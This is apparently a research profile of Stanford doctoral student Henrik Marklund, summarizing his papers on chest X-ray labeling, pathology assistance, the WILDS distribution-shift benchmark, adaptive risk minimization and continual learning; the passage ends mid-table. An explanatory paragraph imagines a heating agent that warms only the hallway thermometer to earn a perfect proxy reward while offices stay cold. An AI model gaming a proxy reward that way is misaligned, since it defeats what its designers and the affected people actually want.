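# Henrik Marklund: Research on Distribution Shift, Learning Agents and AI Misalignment

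## Education, advisers and early work on medical images

Henrik Marklund is a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers want. Marklund's papers date from 2019 onward and cover computer interpretation of medical images, models that fail when their data change, systems that never stop learning and, most recently, the conditions under which a misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. All the papers have co-authors, and some have dozens.

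According to a personal home page, Marklund took an undergraduate degree at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and during college co-founded Knowly, a company that aimed to make corporate training more effective. At Stanford, Marklund first worked in Andrew Ng's research group, applying deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) to health care. Then, as a master's student under Chelsea Finn, Marklund turned to distributional robustness, the study of how to keep a model accurate on data unlike its training data. Marklund continued the medical work as a research fellow at Harvard Medical School, in the group of Pranav Rajpurkar, who had earlier been one of two lead authors on Marklund's first paper.

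Marklund is now a fifth-year doctoral student under Benjamin Van Roy. Van Roy has been on the Stanford faculty since 1998, works on reinforcement learning and alignment, and founded the first US-based research team of the AI company DeepMind, according to Stanford University's *Benjamin Van Roy*. Marklund's alignment papers date from his time with Van Roy. In his earlier medical papers, as in the later work, a model can do well by the measure its builders chose and still not do what they needed.

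### Reading X-rays and biopsies

A neural network that reads chest X-rays has to learn from a very large number of X-rays labeled with the correct findings, and labeling them by hand would take radiologists years. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, took the labels from reports that radiologists had already written. Marklund is seventh of the paper's 20 authors. The team gathered 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital and its outpatient centers between October 2002 and July 2017. They then wrote a program, the labeler, that searches the summary of each report for 14 observations: 12 pathologies, plus "support devices" and "no finding".

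The labeler uses hand-written rules to find phrases from a list drawn up by radiologists, classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combine the mentions into a label for each observation. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. If the report doesn't mention the observation, the label is blank. The order of the rules matters because a simple negation rule can misread an expression of doubt. For example, it would match the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) and record that the patient has no pneumothorax. Irvin and colleagues therefore checked for uncertainty both before and after checking for negation. On 1,000 reports labeled by hand by two radiologists, the labeler's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.969 for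 finding mentions and 0.848 for recognizing uncertainty.

Irvin and colleagues still had to decide how to handle the uncertain labels in training, which were common. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, 12.78% of the training studies had an uncertain label and only 6.78% a positive one. They tried five approaches and compared them on 200 studies, using the majority vote of three radiologists as the truth. The figures below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

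| Treatment of uncertain labels | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation | Edema (fluid in the lungs) | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Count them as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Count them as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
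| Replace them with a first model's predictions | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Make "uncertain" a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

No treatment of uncertain labels was best for every finding, and most of the differences were small for a test of 200 studies. The gap between the best and worst treatment was statistically significant for only two findings. Counting uncertain labels as positive worked best for atelectasis, and giving them their own class worked best for cardiomegaly. Irvin and colleagues explain this by the way radiologists write. A radiologist who notes "possible atelectasis" usually means that atelectasis is the most likely finding. Uncertain cardiomegaly labels mostly come from borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", and a model that never trains on borderline cases will do poorly on them. Irvin and colleagues offered this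 explanation after seeing the results, but one observation supports it. Reports often say "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both labels uncertain, and radiologists who looked at the images often settled on atelectasis and ruled out consolidation. For consolidation, counting uncertain labels as positive gave the lowest score of the five treatments.

The final model used the best treatment for each condition. Irvin and colleagues tested it on 500 further studies, taking the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer, and compared it with three other radiologists. The model did better than all three on cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion, though not better than the three voting together. It did better than two of them on consolidation and worse than all three on atelectasis. Irvin and colleagues did not test whether any of these differences was statistically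 significant, and neither the model nor the radiologists could see the patient's history or earlier X-rays, which radiologists normally use. Three radiologists are also a small sample. The comparison is decent evidence that the model performed in the same range as specialists on a restricted version of their task, but it does not support a stronger conclusion.

It also leaves open what happens when a doctor uses the model. Marklund's next medical paper, *Deep learning assistance for the histopathologic diagnosis of Helicobacter pylori* (Zhou, Marklund and colleagues, 2020), examined that question for a bacterium that infects the stomach. Pathologists look for it in thin slices of stomach tissue under an ordinary stain, which is tedious and imprecise. The team built a deep learning assistant for this task. Marklund is second of ten authors and is credited with equal contribution alongside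 the first author, Sharon Zhou. The study used digital slides of 303 biopsies, with the correct diagnoses determined by a more specific laboratory method that marks the bacterium with antibodies. The team used 47 slides to train the assistant and 126 to tune it. Three experienced pathologists then diagnosed the remaining 130 twice, once with the assistant and once without.

On its own, the assistant did very well, with an AUC of 0.965. On slides that contained the bacterium, pathologists worked faster with the assistant, and their odds of a correct diagnosis were about 13 times as high. On slides without the bacterium, the assistant made them less certain, which was enough to lower their overall accuracy. Across the test, assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 0.435. For a pathologist who is right 90% of the time, that would reduce the odds from nine to one to roughly four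 to one, or 80% accuracy. Overall time per slide hardly changed.

So an accurate model made a group of specialists less accurate. The study used three pathologists and one set of slides, so the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere. The drop in accuracy is still worth taking seriously, because anyone who had looked only at the AUC would have predicted an improvement. Zhou and colleagues concluded that such assistants need work on how they fit into the clinic, especially on the doubt they create.

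### Data from many hospitals

Both studies took their test cases from the same collection as their training cases. A good score on such a test shows that the model can handle similar cases, but gives little indication of how it will perform in a hospital with different scanners, patients and ways of taking pictures. Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift when the data a model is used on differ from its training data. For example, widely used collections of skin images contain few pictures of dark skin. Rajpurkar Lab's *MAIDA* points out that leading models for skin disease do substantially worse on darker skin until developers train them further on more varied pictures. Marklund worked on the general problem in WILDS, a benchmark for distribution shift, and on its medical side in Rajpurkar's group.

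The medical project was MAIDA, short for Medical AI Data for All. Hospitals rarely share images because they worry about the security of patient data, their software suppliers make it hard to get data out, and the infrastructure is expensive. Developers therefore train and test models on what a few hospitals have released. In the VentureBeat article *The future of AI and medical imaging from Nvidia to Harvard*, Rajpurkar called the public data "a very selective sliver" and said that around 40 hospitals were already taking part in MAIDA. A 2024 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Agustina Saenz, Emma Chen, Marklund and Rajpurkar set out the framework.

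Most of the framework deals with administration, which was the main obstacle. A hospital goes through four steps, as HTN reported in *Journal establishes framework for global medical-imaging data sharing*. It first meets the team, reviews the workflow and confirms that it will take part. It then obtains ethical and data-sharing approval, using templates from the team. Next it collects the scans, following written instructions on which patients to include, how to sample them and how to remove identifying details. Finally, it uploads the scans through a link. The team planned to release the collections publicly in stages, starting in 2024.

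MAIDA began with chest X-rays used to detect pneumonia in emergency departments and to check the position of breathing tubes in adult and newborn intensive care. Doctors pass these tubes into the windpipe. According to Rajpurkar Lab, between 7% and 15.5% of them are in the wrong place, which can deprive the patient of oxygen or cause a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Doctors have almost no margin for error when placing the tubes in premature babies.

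The collections were small, with roughly 100 scans per setting, while CheXpert had more than 200,000 in total. A hundred scans are too few to train a large model from scratch, but MAIDA's stated purpose was mainly to evaluate models. For that, 100 scans can be enough to detect a serious failure, but not to measure small differences in accuracy reliably. If a model gets 90 of 100 scans right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

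A further study of the breathing-tube problem addressed privacy differently. *International Retrospective Observational Study of Continual Learning for AI...* (Chen, Saenz and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly 60 authors, with Marklund fourth. The researchers trained the model on one hospital's data after another's, without pooling the images. According to *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025), a notice from Osaka Metropolitan University, the one Japanese institution that took part, this made the model better at detecting where the tube was despite the differences between sites. Continual learning in the full sense is learning that never ends, from a stream of data that may keep changing. It became one of the main subjects of Marklund's doctoral work.

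### Agents, rewards and values

An X-ray model receives a picture and returns a probability, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Most of Marklund's work with Van Roy is about systems whose outputs do affect what they receive next. MIT LIDS's *Benjamin Van Roy* describes Van Roy's subject as how an agent in a poorly understood environment can learn to make effective decisions over time. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A program that controls the heating of an office building can illustrate the terms.

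The program is an agent, a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Every hour it reads the temperature and sets the boiler, and what it does at six o'clock affects what it reads at seven. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A very simple one would be to run the boiler whenever the temperature is below 19 degrees. An agent learns by changing its policy.

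To compare policies, the designer needs a reward function, which scores states or outcomes by how much the designer wants them. Suppose that an hour in which everyone in the building is comfortable scores 1 and an hour in which everyone is cold scores 0. The program can't measure comfort, but it has a thermometer in the hallway, so the designer gives it a score for keeping the hallway at 21 degrees. That score is a proxy reward, an imperfect reward function that the agent optimizes in place of the true one. For many policies the two rewards roughly agree, since a warm hallway usually means warm offices. But a program that can control each radiator separately could heat the hallway, leave the offices cold to save fuel, and still get a perfect proxy reward. This would be a small case of misalignment, in which an agent pursues something other than what its designer wants.

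Reward concerns the present state, but a good decision must also account for what comes after. The value function gives the future reward an agent can expect from a given state under the policy it follows from there. A cold building at six in the morning with the boiler running has low reward but high value, because it will be warm when people arrive. If the building is warm but the fuel tank is nearly empty and no delivery is due, the reward is high and the value is low. An agent with a sensible value function will rate a full tank highly, even though people do not want one for its own sake.

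Total reward is awkward to work with when an agent has no natural stopping point, because a mediocre heating policy and an excellent one both add up to infinity over an unlimited run. Theorists therefore often compare policies by their average reward per time step. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the hourly scores, the average reward is the number that (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T approaches as the number of hours T grows. If one policy scores 0.8 every hour from the start, and another scores nothing for a month as it learns the building and 0.9 every hour after that, their average rewards are 0.8 and 0.9. The second policy is better by this measure, and the lost month doesn't count. Any loss that eventually ends disappears from the average in this way, while a loss that goes on forever, such as one from a boiler that the agent has damaged beyond repair, counts in full.

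## Distribution shift: adaptive risk minimization and the WILDS benchmark, 2020 to 2022

As a master's student, Marklund worked on two projects about distribution shift. Adaptive risk minimization trains models to adjust themselves to new data. WILDS, which he worked on with a much larger group, collects realistic cases in which models do badly on new data, so that researchers can test whether such methods help.

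The first project produced *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Marvin Zhang of UC Berkeley, Marklund and Nikita Dhawan contributed equally to the paper, and Finn is the last author.

### Adapting before predicting

The paper's main example is a program that reads handwriting. Some people write a "2" with a loop, which can look just like another person's "a". A model trained on many past users may read the ambiguous character as "2" for everyone. But a new user usually writes more than one character, and if the same page contains several 2s without loops, the ambiguous character is probably an "a". A model can use this evidence without any labels. In an earlier version of the paper, the trained model misread one such "a" as "2" when it had two unlabeled characters from the user, and read it correctly when it had 50.

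Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization, looks for the parameters with the lowest average error over all training examples. The parameters then stay fixed. Adaptive risk minimization instead needs training data sorted into domains, which are groups of examples with a common origin, such as one user's handwriting or one hospital's scans. It has two components. The prediction model g, with parameters θ, turns an input x into a predicted label. The adaptation model h, with parameters φ, takes θ and a batch of K unlabeled inputs from a single domain and produces adjusted parameters θ′. Training looks for the θ and φ that minimize

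E_z E_(x₁,y₁),…,(x_K,y_K) from z [ (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(g(xₖ; θ′), yₖ) ], where θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K; φ).

Here E is an average, z is a randomly chosen training domain, the pairs (xₖ, yₖ) are inputs from that domain with their correct labels, and ℓ measures the error of one prediction. Unlike in ordinary training, the error depends on the adapted parameters θ′, so how well the model would have done before adapting doesn't matter.

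Training repeats a short loop. The program picks a domain, draws K labeled examples and passes only the inputs to h, which produces θ′. The prediction model g uses θ′ to label all K inputs, and the program compares the results with the correct labels. It then changes θ and φ slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, h adjusts the model using a batch of unlabeled inputs from a new domain, and g labels that same batch. Training therefore includes the same adaptation and labeling steps as later use, an approach researchers call meta-learning, or learning to learn.

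Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of h. In the first, a separate context network turns each input in the batch into a list of numbers and averages these lists. The prediction model receives the average alongside every input, so it labels each character using a summary of the whole batch.

The second version uses batch normalization layers, which many networks already contain. These layers rescale the signals inside the network by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. At test time, they normally use values stored during training. Suppose a signal averages 5 on the training slides but 8 on slides from a hospital that uses a darker stain. With the stored mean, the signal for that hospital's slides stays 3 units too high on average. Recomputing the mean from the new batch removes this difference. Other researchers had already recomputed these values at test time. Zhang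 and colleagues added drawing each training batch from a single domain, so that the network learns to work with domain-specific values. With a standard software library, this version requires changing one line of code.

In the third version, a small network learns a loss function that needs no labels. It scores each of the prediction model's K outputs, and h then adjusts the parameters by one step, θ′ = θ − α∇‖v‖. Here v is the list of scores, ‖v‖ is its length as a vector, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and α is the step size. Training shapes the scoring network so that a step that lowers its scores also tends to reduce the real error.

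Adapting to a domain from unlabeled inputs can work only if those inputs carry information about the right labels. Zhang and colleagues state this condition precisely using a theorem by Gilles Blanchard and co-authors. If the distribution of inputs in a domain fully determines how inputs map to labels, then an ideal adaptive model that knows this distribution exactly does as well in almost every domain as the best possible model for that domain. Informally, the condition is that an expert who saw only unlabeled inputs from the domain could label them correctly. If two users drew identical characters but meant different things by them, their unlabeled handwriting would not show which meaning each intended.

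The experiments covered four image tasks. The first used digits rotated by up to 130 degrees, with few training examples at the steepest angles, and the second used handwriting from 35 new users. The other two, CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, used small photographs with artificial corruptions. For these, the models were trained on 56 corruptions and tested on 22 others. The table gives accuracy in percent on the worst test domain.

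| Method | Rotated digits | Handwriting | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.5 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 20.3 |
| Robust training on the worst domain | 79.9 | 57.5 | 49.3 | 14.2 |
| Features that look alike across domains (better of two methods) | 82.4 | 65.4 | 53.9 | 20.4 |
| Recomputed batch normalization only | 78.0 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 26.5 |
| Test-time training on a rotation task | 81.1 | 68.6 | 61.5 | 27.6 |
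| Adaptive risk minimization, context network | 88.0 | 70.9 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Adaptive risk minimization, batch normalization | 83.3 | 64.5 | 61.7 | 28.3 |
| Adaptive risk minimization, learned loss | 88.9 | 67.0 | 61.2 | 25.4 |

The best score in every column comes from one of the three versions of adaptive risk minimization, but not always the same one, so the method had three attempts at each task. On CIFAR-10-C, its lead over the best earlier method is well within the noise. Its leads on rotated digits and handwriting are much better supported. On handwriting, the context network also raised average accuracy from 79.1% to 86.4%. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on batches mixed from all domains, its worst-case accuracy on rotated digits fell from 88.0% to 63.5%, which suggests that the improvement came from training on separate domains.

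The sizes of the gains deserve some caution. In the earlier version of the paper, the batch-normalization variant beat ordinary training by 21.5 points on the worst CIFAR-10-C corruption, but in the final version it led by 7.6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes in their results to reworked code, more tuning of all the methods and efforts to standardize results across their computers. They had also picked the four tasks because adaptation could plausibly help there. WILDS provided a tougher test because its shifts were chosen for other reasons.

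### Ten shifts from real applications

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets in which the training and test data differ as they might in practice. Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa of Stanford contributed equally as first authors, Marklund is third of 23, and Finn and Percy Liang are the last two. Zhang and Berkeley's Sergey Levine worked on both WILDS and adaptive risk minimization. The group also included people who worked with ecologists and plant scientists, and researchers from a drug company, because the data came from fields where people were already struggling with such shifts. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2021.

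Researchers at the time often tested their methods on artificial shifts, such as recolored digits or a switch from cartoons to photographs. Methods that worked on these shifts did not reliably work on others. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

WILDS treats all data as a mixture of domains. If P_d is the distribution of examples in domain d, the training distribution is Σ_d q_d^train P_d and the test distribution is Σ_d q_d^test P_d, where the weights q give each domain's share. In domain generalization, the training and test data have no domains in common, as when a model is trained on data from some hospitals and then used in another. The usual goal is low average error. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the shares change, and the goal is low error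 on the worst domain. For example, a model that classifies land use from satellite images can have many training images from the Americas and few from Africa. The paper reports one case where accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Several WILDS datasets combine both kinds of shift.

The next table shows how ordinary training performs inside and outside the training distribution, followed by the best result outside it among three methods designed for distribution shift. Figures are percentages, except for poverty, where they are correlations with survey data.

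| Dataset and task | What changes | Inside | Outside | Best of three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species in photos | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Camelyon17: tumor in tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: activity of molecules | Molecular structure | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in photos | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 |
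| CivilComments: toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| FMoW: land use from satellite | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite | Country, urban or rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Amazon: stars from review text | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150: code completion | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The measures differ by row. For animals, the score weights every species equally, since the rare ones often matter most. For comments and reviews, the "inside" figure is an average over everyone. The "outside" figure is for the worst group in the comments row and for the reviewer at the 10th percentile in the reviews row.

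A dataset had to meet three conditions to be included in WILDS. Its shift had to cause a large drop in performance. The split between training and test data had to reflect a real use, which the group worked out with experts in each field. The problem also had to be solvable in principle, so every training set covers several domains and records the domain of each example. Koh and colleagues also examined driving photographs, Yelp reviews and other data, but left them out when the shifts had little effect on performance or the comparison was too unclear. Because WILDS was selected for hard cases, its performance gaps can't be used to estimate how often distribution shift is a serious problem.

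The performance gap caused by a distribution shift is hard to measure. A model trained on European wheat fields might do worse on North American ones because the fields are unfamiliar, or because the wheat grows more densely there and is harder for any model to count. To separate the two explanations, when they had enough data from the test domains, Koh and colleagues included some of it in the training data for a second model and tested both models on the same domains. The second model did much better, so the difficulty of the test images alone did not explain the gap.

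### A tumor detector in a new hospital

Camelyon17, which is medical like some of Marklund's other work, consists of small square images cut from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The model must decide whether the center of each square contains tumor from breast cancer. Three hospitals supplied the 302,436 training squares, a fourth supplied 34,904 for choosing settings, and the fifth supplied 85,054 for the test. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its images looked the most distinctive. Half the squares in each set contain tumor, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

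Ordinary training gave 93.2% accuracy on unused squares from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The first figure is somewhat inflated because those squares came from the same 30 slides as the training squares. When the researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Much of the drop is clearly due to the model's unfamiliarity with the new hospital's slides, and earlier research suggests that the main cause is differences in how hospitals stain them.

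Results at the fifth hospital also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Some of the models did well at all five hospitals, but a developer could not reliably identify them from their results at the first four.

### Why the existing methods fell short

Koh and colleagues tested three methods on every dataset they could. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best simple classifier would differ between domains. Group DRO concentrates training on the domain with the highest error.

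Only the comments dataset showed a clear improvement. Toxicity models tend to associate the mention of certain groups with toxicity, and Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0% by giving more weight to neglected examples. CORAL and IRM also helped, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their software sampling small groups more often. The comments dataset was also the only pure case of subpopulation shift, where the model has at least some training examples from the domain it will face. A model tested on a new hospital has no examples from it, and training the network to represent three hospitals alike doesn't guarantee that it will represent a new one the same way. Koh and colleagues point out that the methods were mostly designed for other settings, and that WILDS has many more training domains than earlier benchmarks, which future methods might exploit.

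Zhang and colleagues ran the batch-normalization version of adaptive risk minimization on the five image-classification and satellite tasks that suited it, and the results were very uneven. At the fifth hospital it reached 87.2% accuracy, against 70.3% for ordinary training, but recomputing the normalization values without any special training gave 88.6%, so the special training didn't account for the gain. It did help on genetic treatments, where ordinary training reached 29.9%, recomputation alone 20.0%, and the full method 31.2%. The full method did much worse than ordinary training on land use (24.6% against 32.3%) and animal species (23.2 against 31.0).

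One plausible reason for the difference is that normalization removes relevant changes along with irrelevant ones. The tumor data contain equal numbers of healthy and cancerous squares at every hospital, so a change in the average signal mostly reflects staining. At a wildlife camera, the average also depends on which animals live nearby, so subtracting it may remove information that helps identify them.

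### Adding unlabeled data

Labels are expensive, but hospitals, satellites and wildlife cameras produce many unlabeled images. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, ICLR 2022) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and left the labeled data and evaluation metrics unchanged. Marklund and Sara Beery contributed the wildlife data, 819,120 images from 3,215 additional cameras. Marklund and Tony Lee also set up the website and leaderboards. Sagawa, Koh and Liang started the project, and Finn was one of the advisers.

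The group compared three families of methods in more than 600 experiments. CORAL and the related method DANN are designed to make the network represent labeled and unlabeled data similarly. In self-training methods (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student), a model labels the unlabeled examples and then trains on those labels. Self-supervised methods first train a model on a task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words, and then train it on the real task with labeled data.

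Most of the methods did no better than ordinary training, and the clear successes were on tumors and land use. For tumors, varying the colors and cropping out parts of the labeled training images raised the score of ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0%. Noisy Student then reached 86.7%, and SwAV, a self-supervised method for images, reached 91.4%. On land use, ordinary training scored 34.8%, Noisy Student 37.8% and SwAV 36.3%. FixMatch, which like Noisy Student labels its own training data, scored only 71.0% on tumors. It revises those labels constantly from the start, which Sagawa and colleagues suspect hurts performance, while Noisy Student first trains a model fully and revises them much more slowly.

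None of the methods tested improved results on wildlife, molecules, wheat, poverty or text. The successful image methods depend on altering a picture without changing its label, and researchers had no equally good way to alter a molecule or a sentence. Cropping a wheat photograph can remove the objects the model is supposed to find. Faulty software probably doesn't explain the failures, because every method except CORAL beat ordinary training on an older benchmark that tests the shift from photographs to sketches.

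On the wildlife dataset, ordinary training scored 32.2, and no method beat that score by using extra images without labels. When the researchers supplied the correct labels for extra images, the score rose to 44.0. This suggests that the images contained much useful information that the methods of the time couldn't extract without labels.

### Validation data, tuning and pretrained models

These comparisons all depend on how researchers choose settings such as the learning rate. WILDS researchers tune them on labeled data from a separate set of shifted domains, such as the fourth hospital. This could give models information about shift that a real developer might lack, but Koh and colleagues reply that these domains differ from the test domains, so the tuning leaks nothing about the test. When they tuned on data from the training domains instead, the gaps remained. Accuracy on tumors fell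 from 70.3% to 65.8%, and results on most other datasets changed by about a point or less.

A related complaint is that the original WILDS comparison favored ordinary training. Koh and colleagues generally tuned the settings for ordinary training and reused them for the other methods, apart from searching over the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties. Sagawa and colleagues largely addressed this in the extension by tuning each method separately on each dataset, and they still found few improvements. They agree that tuning remains a weak point, because methods that use unlabeled data have more settings than ordinary training, those settings matter a lot, and a developer has no labeled data from where the model will be used.

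Relying on a single test hospital creates another risk, because researchers who keep trying variations will eventually find one that happens to suit it. Koh and colleagues ask developers to use the test data only for final evaluations and, for the tumor task, to report results from ten training runs. These rules limit accidental overfitting, but a good result still shows only that a method works in one new hospital.

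A more basic objection is that large models pretrained on enough varied data may not need special methods for distribution shift. WILDS has a separate leaderboard for models that use outside data. Sagawa and colleagues note that many of their own models were already pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, or on general text, and still did poorly outside the training distribution. That was a reasonable reply in 2021, when the default networks were small ones such as ResNet-50 and DistilBERT, but it doesn't settle the question for later models trained on far more data. The scores above are best read as results for those early networks. Testing newer models is also difficult because WILDS draws on public datasets, so a model pretrained on much of the web may already have seen images from the supposedly new cameras and hospitals.

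## Agents that keep learning and infer what people want, 2023 to 2024

The models in WILDS learn only from a fixed collection of examples. In two papers with Van Roy, Marklund studied agents that keep learning. The papers cover what such an agent should aim for when it can't remember everything, and how a neural network can stay able to learn as its data keep changing. A third paper is about how an agent can work out what people want from their choices, even when those people are wrong about how the world works.

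### What a continual learner should aim for

Researchers often test continual learning by checking how well a system still does earlier tasks. Saurabh Kumar, Marklund and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this puts too much weight on memory. Kumar and Marklund contributed equally to the monograph, which *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning* published in 2025.

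Its running example is an agent that predicts the next day's electricity price. A common design trains a new network from scratch at the end of each month on the past twelve months of data. This keeps the agent up to date, but it wastes the computation that went into earlier networks, and the agent can never learn anything that takes more than a year of data. With unlimited computing power, it could retrain on its whole history every day, and forgetting would not be a problem. Kumar and colleagues therefore put the limit on computation into the objective itself:

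maximize lim inf_{T→∞} E_π[(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)/T], subject to a limit on computation per time step.

Here π is the agent's policy, R_t is the reward at step t, and E_π is the expected value under that policy. If the running average never settles, the "lim inf" is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. The monograph leaves the exact form of the computational limit open, but mostly treats it as a fixed number of arithmetic operations per step.

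Under this objective, a memory is worth keeping only if it will help later. Forgetting how to do a task does no harm if the task never comes back. Even if it does come back, forgetting may do little harm if the agent relearns the task quickly, like a software engineer who brushes up on a programming language at the start of a year-long project.

Average reward doesn't reflect any loss that eventually ends, like the lost month in the heating example. Kumar and colleagues accept this limitation, but reply that when the world keeps changing, a slow learner falls behind after every change, which lowers its average. That is a good answer for slow learning in general, but the average still doesn't reflect a single bad start.

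### Regret, forgetting and implasticity

Theorists often judge a learning agent by its regret, meaning how much less reward it earns per step than an agent that knew from the start what there was to learn. In ordinary learning problems, regret approaches zero as the agent gathers data. If the agent's memory is limited, regret may never approach zero, even if the world stays the same.

In the monograph's example, an agent sees a string of 0s and 1s in which each bit differs from the previous one with a fixed but unknown probability p. It earns 1 for each correct guess of the next bit. An agent with plenty of memory can estimate p, and its regret vanishes. An agent that can store only one bit has no room for a good estimate, so it stores the latest bit and guesses according to its initial belief about p. If every value of p was equally likely at the start, this agent is right half the time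 however long it runs, while one that knew p would be right three-quarters of the time on average.

Kumar and colleagues also split the error caused by limited memory into two parts. Write U_t for what the agent remembers after step t, O_t for its latest observation and F for everything it will observe later. I(A; B | C) is the information that A and B share and that C does not already contain. For a prediction problem whose statistics are stable over time and whose inputs are independent of the past, the long-run error is

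I(F; U_{t−1} | U_t, O_t) + I(F; O_t | U_t).

The first term, forgetting, is information about the future that was in the old memory but is in neither the new memory nor the latest observation. The second, implasticity, is information about the future that was in the latest observation but that the agent failed to take in. Neither term includes information that has no bearing on the future.

A small example shows how implasticity and forgetting trade off. An agent tracks a drifting quantity by updating its estimate U from noisy measurements Y with the rule U_{t+1} = U_t + α(Y_{t+1} − U_t), plus a rounding error because its memory is finite. A larger step size α takes in more of each new measurement and overwrites more of the old estimate, so over most of its range implasticity falls and forgetting rises. The best α depends on how fast the quantity drifts but not on how much the agent can remember.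 For one level of measurement noise, the monograph's formula gives about 0.59 when successive values have a correlation of 0.9, and about 0.25 when it is 0.99.

This analysis assumes that the agent makes the best possible prediction from whatever it remembers. Real networks often don't, so the monograph also includes simulations. One used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task applied a fixed shuffle to the pixels and to the labels, so a network could carry little over from one shuffle to another. Every second task used the same shuffle, and the tasks in between used shuffles that never recurred. The simulation had 100 shuffles with 400 images each, and the agent received 16 images per time step. In tasks of 2,000 steps, it saw each image about 80 times, enough to reach 100% accuracy.

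Two agents stored old examples to retrain on, one up to a million and the other up to 1,000. The agent with the smaller memory quickly forgot the shuffles that never came back, but its average accuracy was similar to the other's. Another agent erased its network and its stored examples after every task. It did worse than an agent that never reset when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but only slightly worse when they lasted 20,000, because relearning then took up a small part of each task. Kumar and colleagues next shrank the network's hidden layers from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and 10. As the network got smaller, the agent that reset itself began to outperform the one that never did. At 10 units, the agent that never reset became less accurate over time.

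The researchers built these tasks so that most old knowledge would be useless, and they used only three random seeds. The simulation illustrates what the objective rewards, but it can't show how much of what a real system learns is safe to forget.

### Pulling weights back to where they started

The decline of the smallest network is an example of plasticity loss. After training on a long series of changing tasks, a network often learns the next one more slowly than a new network would. Researchers have blamed units that output zero for every input and so stop changing, weights that have grown very large, and layers whose units carry overlapping information. None of these fully explains the problem. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023) propose a very simple remedy based on the fact that new networks learn well.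 Van Roy's *Publications* lists the paper under the 2024 CoLLAs conference.

Their method, L2 Init, adds one term to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_train(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here θ lists the network's weights, θ₀ lists their random starting values, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In plain gradient descent with step size α, the penalty moves each weight a fraction 2αλ of the way back to its starting value at every step. If α and λ are both 0.01, a weight that does not affect the training loss moves halfway back in about 3,500 steps. A weight that matters for the current task stays at a useful value because the training loss counteracts the penalty.

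Ordinary L2 regularization instead penalizes ‖θ‖², which also keeps weights from growing too large but pulls them toward zero. The gradient for a weight leading into a unit is proportional to the weights leading out of it, and vice versa, so if both are close to zero, neither changes much. Pulling all weights toward zero can also make a layer's units more alike. Regularizing toward the random starting values avoids both problems.

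Kumar and colleagues tested the method on five series of image-classification tasks. They gave the network no signal when one task ended and the next began.

| Problem | What changes between tasks | Images per task | Passes through the images | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | The shuffle of the pixels | 10,000 | 1 | 500 |
| Random Label MNIST | Random labels on the same images | 1,200 | 400 | 50 |
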